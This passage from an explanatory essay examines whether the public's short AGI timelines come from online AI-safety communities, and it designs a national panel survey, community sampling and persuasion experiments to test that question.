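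Listeners hear more than one side. Two weeks later, Patel published a debate in which Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at only about 20%. Counting the podcast's audience would therefore show how many people had heard the arguments but not how many had accepted them.

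### What the public reads, watches and uses

Most Americans probably never visit the forums. According to Bryson Gillette, people in the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Those who knew most about what AI can do relied mainly on science communicators and traditional news, and everyone else mainly on social media and traditional news.

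Respondents most often said they trusted AI researchers at universities and international bodies for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody, rising to 35% among people who had never used AI. University researchers mostly expect AGI later than the online communities do, so if the public took its timelines from the people it trusts most, it would probably expect AGI later than it does.

Any of these sources could still pass on the communities' ideas. A newspaper article may quote Kokotajlo, and a science communicator may have read *AI 2027*. Bryson Gillette asked where people got information about AI in general, but not where they got the date they gave. Research on news habits has the same limitation, because it can show that someone watches television news but not what persuaded them that AGI was five years away. Nobody seems to have traced the public's AI timelines back to particular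 sources.

Films showed the public intelligent machines long before LessWrong opened in 2009. *The Terminator*, released in 1984, set its war between humans and machines in 2029. Jacob Metcalf, who studies AI's effects on society, told Hendrix that ordinary people think of that film when they hear about existential risk from AI. Poll respondents asked about "superhuman AI" can picture it from a film without having heard any argument about timelines.

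Using AI can also persuade people that AGI is close. Someone who watches a chatbot write a working program in a minute may reach that conclusion without anyone suggesting it. By autumn 2025, 46% of American adults used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them little or not at all.

The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in these movements and now criticises them, would probably give the communities some of the credit even here. Torres told Hendrix that people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today without them, since their ideas inspired the founders of DeepMind and influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be true of the companies, but Donald Michie was already asking computer scientists in 1972 when machines would reach human intelligence, decades before any of the forums opened. And someone impressed by ChatGPT has not adopted a forum's timeline just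 because the forum's readers influenced the company that made it.

The older surveys provide the best evidence that the public did not get its early dates from the forums. In 2016 the median LessWrong reader put the singularity after 2060, yet in 2018 the median American thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all work by 2028. LessWrong readers were forecasting a more extreme event, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirty years. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so Americans must have based their dates on something else, such as films, news reports about AI or guesswork.

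## What study would settle the question

No existing survey records when people expect AGI, how firmly they expect it, and where they got the idea. Researchers could collect all three with ordinary methods. They would interview about 6,000 randomly chosen adults in one country, interview them again six months later, and ask the same questions of samples from the online communities and several professions.

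### The questions

Everyone would read about the same milestone: AI systems, on sale to anyone, that can do at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job at least as well as a skilled professional. Physical work is left out because it made some AI safety leaders give later dates. The interview would then run in this order:

1. Will such AI ever exist? (It already does, it will, it never will, or don't know.)
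2. If it will, by what year is it as likely as not to exist?
3. What is the chance that it will exist by the end of 2036? (Don't know allowed.)
4. How confident are you, and how much had you thought about this before today?
5. What is the main reason for your answer, in your own words?
6. Where did you first come across the idea that AI might get this far soon, and roughly when?
7. How well do you know each of these websites, authors and podcasts?

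Comparing the second and third answers shows whether a respondent is consistent, since someone who writes 2034 should give at least a 50% chance by 2036. The questions are about the milestone, not what other people will say, which avoids the confusion over LEAP's first survey.

The list of names has to come last, or it would suggest answers to the question about where respondents first heard of short timelines. Field used a five-step scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well" and included both familiar and obscure terms. A list for the public could do the same, starting with Sam Altman and ending with LessWrong and Daniel Kokotajlo. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 62% of American adults had heard of OpenAI and 18% of Altman, but only about 1% had heard of 80,000 Hours.

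Interviewers would also have to ask about arguments people heard second-hand. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026) reported a poll taken after warnings from industry figures had made the news. Someone who heard one of those warnings on the radio may have picked up an argument from an online forum without having heard of the forum.

These answers will have limits, because many people won't remember where they first heard the idea, and the reason they give may be one they thought of during the interview. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* draws on a survey that asked a similar question about effective altruism, so the wording can at least follow a tested example.

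### The samples

| Group | Source of names | Complete interviews | Margin of error for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Random addresses | 4,200 | ±1.5 points |
| Online communities | Random draws from accounts active in the past year | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| AI researchers | Authors at the main AI conferences | 1,000 | ±3 points |
| Four other professions, such as law, medicine, economics and software outside AI | Professional registers and staff lists | 400 each | ±5 points |

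The figure of 4,200 comes from the standard formula for a random sample, where p is the share to estimate and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence:

People needed = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 ÷ margin)²

For a share of 1% and a margin of 0.3 percentage points:

0.01 × 0.99 × (1.96 ÷ 0.003)² ≈ 4,200

A share of 1% is a sensible target because roughly 1% of Americans really know what effective altruism is. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many respondents, and weighting the sample to match the population would increase the number needed further.

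If 70% of people take part again after six months, researchers need 6,000 at the start to finish with 4,200. Fors Connolly and colleagues needed several reminders and a paper questionnaire to get answers from about a quarter of the Swedes they invited. At that rate, 6,000 first interviews would take about 24,000 invitations. The invitations should describe the topic as technology and work, so that people who follow AI aren't the main ones to reply.

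In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) have already asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the same set of AI scenarios. Forecasts for the economy varied much more within each group than between groups. None of the five groups was a sample of the online communities, so the study doesn't show whether members of those communities would stand out.

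### What each explanation predicts

| | Confined to the communities | Spread from the communities | Arose widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm believers with no exposure, even second-hand | Almost none | Few | Many |
| Rise in belief with exposure, after allowing for education and AI use | Steep | Steep | Shallow |
| What came first | Exposure, or membership soon after belief | Exposure | Often belief |
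| First sources | Forums, blogs and members | The same, plus reporters and podcasters who drew on them | Films, news, work, using AI |
| Reasons | The communities' arguments | The communities' arguments | Varied |

To measure the rise, researchers would fit a model to everyone's answers:

Log-odds of belief = a + b × exposure + c × education + d × AI use

The odds are the chance that a person believes in short timelines divided by the chance that they don't, and b shows how much the odds grow with each step of exposure. Suppose exposure has five levels. If 5% of people at the lowest level believe and each step triples the odds, 81% believe at the highest level. If 20% believe at the lowest level and each step multiplies the odds by only 1.2, 34% believe at the highest. The first result would be evidence that the belief comes from the communities, and the second would be evidence against that.

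Adjusting for AI use could hide some of the effect of online communities. Reading LessWrong might lead a person to try the newest models, and using them might then convince that person that timelines are short. The adjustment would attribute this belief to AI use, although the forum started the process. Researchers should publish the results with and without the adjustment.

People who don't know which group each answer came from would sort the reasons respondents give by argument. They would count the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, and so speed up its own progress, as one of the communities' arguments, but not "I saw it write my son's homework." Two people can think of the same argument separately, so matching reasons are weaker evidence of where a belief came from than a first source that predates it.

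Researchers could also use the national sample to test whether the communities contain most of the firm believers. They might call someone a firm believer if the person gives a date within ten years in both interviews, had thought about the subject before the first one and can offer a reason. If none of the 4,200 people qualifies, the true share is very probably below 3 ÷ 4,200, or about 0.07%. That is about 190,000 adults in a country the size of the United States, few enough for a community of 200,000 people to contain most of them. If there were more than 400,000 firm believers, about 0.15% of adults, the community could not contain most of them.

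If 21 people qualify as firm believers, the share is about 0.5%, or 1.3 million adults. Even if all 200,000 members were firm believers, they would make up only about 15% of the total. Testing a community of 10,000 would require a much larger survey, because researchers could conclude that most firm believers belonged to it only if they found none among about 78,000 outsiders.

### Most apparent members may not be members

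Suppose 1% of the public belongs to one of the communities, and 2% of all answers to the membership question are wrong. A sample of 4,200 people would then include 42 members, 41 of whom would say so. But 2% of the other 4,158, or 83 people, would also say they are members, so two thirds of the 124 apparent members would not be members.

Counting non-members as members would make the communities' beliefs look closer to everyone else's than they are. Suppose 60% of real members and 20% of everyone else believe in short timelines. If only about a third of the apparent members are real, 33% of the apparent members believe in short timelines, and a threefold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

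The same problem caused a dispute about American elections. A claim that some non-citizens had voted rested on a large survey. *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* (Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, 2015) tested the claim by looking at people who had answered that survey in both 2010 and 2012. Of those who said they were citizens in 2010, 99.9% said so again in 2012, but there were so many citizens that the remaining 0.1% came to 20 people. Those 20 were among only 105 people who called themselves non-citizens in 2012. The other 85 had also called themselves non-citizens in 2010, and none of them had a valid vote that year.

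Richman, Earnest and Chattha replied in *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking* (2016) that their evidence of non-citizen participation survived several checks of this kind. The two sides still disagree about non-citizen voting, but both rely on asking the same people twice.

In the example, asking twice works very well if the mistakes are random slips, because about 40 real members and fewer than two outsiders would say yes both times. It works much less well if the same people exaggerate every time. If 1% of outsiders always claim to be members, about half of those who say yes twice are outsiders.

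Survey respondents often exaggerate what they know. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 12% of Americans claimed to have heard of effective altruism, and 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. People who said they understood effective altruism had to explain it, and the researchers rejected explanations copied from the internet. About 1% passed. Will MacAskill and Nick Bostrom are well known inside the movement, but about as many people claimed to have heard of an invented person as of either of them.

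So the list of websites and authors should include some that don't exist. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, a fifth of the items were fake, and the measure still worked when researchers warned people about the fakes. Multiple-choice questions can then remove most of the exaggerators. Someone who guesses on two four-option questions has a 1 in 16 chance of getting both right, so about 3 of the 42 persistent exaggerators would pass.

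These checks measure knowledge, not influence. A journalist may know who Yudkowsky is and reject all his arguments, while a casual reader who fails the quiz may have gotten their AI timeline from his essays.

### Reaching members through other members

The best sample of the communities would come from the sites' own user lists. The staff of the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, could email the survey to a random selection of its logged-in users. That would avoid relying on volunteers but miss people who read without an account and people who belong to AI safety circles mainly through friends and work.

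Respondent-driven sampling can reach some of them. Health researchers use it to study groups with no membership list, such as people who inject drugs. Columbia Public Health's *Respondent-Driven Sampling* traces the method to a 1997 article by Douglas Heckathorn. Researchers start with a few members, called seeds, and usually pay each one to recruit up to three others, who recruit others in turn.

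People with many contacts are more likely to receive an invitation, so researchers give them less weight:

Estimated share = sum of (1 ÷ contacts) for believers ÷ sum of (1 ÷ contacts) for everyone

If a study recruited a believer with 40 contacts in the community, a believer with 20, and a sceptic with 10, a simple count would put believers at 67%. Weighting each recruit by 1 divided by their number of contacts would put believers at 0.075 ÷ 0.175, or 43%.

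Estimates from respondent-driven sampling can be very imprecise. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated the method on 85 real social networks, 84 of school pupils and one of drug users, sex workers and their contacts, drawing 10,000 samples of 500 people from each. The estimates were right on average, but they varied so much from sample to sample that 500 recruits typically gave only as much information as 45 to 85 people picked at random. Ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time did so only about half to two thirds of the time. The simulations also assumed ideal conditions, in which everyone invited takes part.

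At that level of precision, estimating a 50% share to within five points would take between about 2,300 and 4,200 recruits. Rethink Priorities once estimated that there were only 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists. The method also does badly when people with the same trait mostly know one another, as AI safety researchers with short timelines probably do, and it can't reach a reader who has never met another member. It's worth using to find people the sites' own lists would miss, but not as the main sample.

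### Going back after six months

If belief rises steeply with exposure, the forums could be persuading people, or people who already expect AGI soon could be seeking them out. Interviewing the same people a second time would help tell these apart. If the forums persuade people, those who start reading them between the interviews should move towards earlier dates more than similar people who don't. If believers seek out the forums, people who gave early dates in the first interview should be more likely than others to start reading them.

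The national sample would contain too few new readers to show this. If 1% of the 4,200 people started reading in those six months, that would be 42 people, and the estimated share of them who believed in short timelines would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

A better study would recruit several hundred people as they open accounts on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum and compare them with people who have just signed up for something else related to AI, such as a programming course. Some newcomers will have read the site for years before registering, so the first interview should ask how long they have been reading it.

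The first interview could change the result, because someone who sees LessWrong on a list may then look it up. Researchers can check for this by showing the list to a random half of the sample at the first interview and to everyone at the second.

Re-interviewing people cannot establish what happened before the study began. Someone who came to believe in 2023 that AGI would arrive soon can only report what they remember, and the heads of AI companies formed their views even earlier. The study could show whether the communities are spreading the belief now, but their role in 2015 may have been larger or smaller.

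### Testing persuasion directly

An experiment can show whether people change their AI timelines when they hear the communities' arguments. The closest existing one is by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no date.

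According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the date in the text people read made little difference to when they thought jobs would disappear. Only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about losing work, perhaps because people found it more believable. The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three texts together did increase concern about unemployment, but not support for policies such as a basic income.

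This is evidence against the idea that people adopt any date they hear. But the texts gave a forecast with little of the reasoning behind it, and the outcome was job losses, not AGI. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect. Groups of that size would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points in the share of people holding a belief, and smaller differences would be easier to miss.

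Longer and more personal persuasion may work better. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

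There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and people may have felt they should agree with the speaker. The question was also about danger rather than timelines. But before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as people who didn't. If exposure to the arguments had a strong effect, the two groups' estimates should have differed, unless the talk's title had attracted only newcomers who were already worried.

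A poll of about 570 Americans, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, shows how easily such an experiment can mislead. Each person saw one of eleven arguments that AI is dangerous. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate of the risk, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven was just a dummy claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

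A better experiment would use about 4,200 new people, so as not to influence the main sample, and divide them into four groups:

- One reads a long extract from *AI 2027*.
- One reads about what current AI systems can do, with no forecast.
- One reads a case for expecting AGI much later.
- One reads about an unrelated use of AI.

With 1,050 people in each group, researchers could detect a difference of about six points. If the extract moves people's dates much more than the description of current systems does, the communities' arguments add something that people don't get from watching AI improve. If both texts have the same effect, the arguments may not matter much.

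Researchers would need to ask again months later, and even then the setting could exaggerate the effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with a chatbot during a survey moved people's opinions by a substantial 0.36 standard deviations, but eight weeks of subtle persuasion during normal use of an AI assistant had little effect. People who scroll past a post about *AI 2027* are far less attentive than people a researcher has paid to read it.
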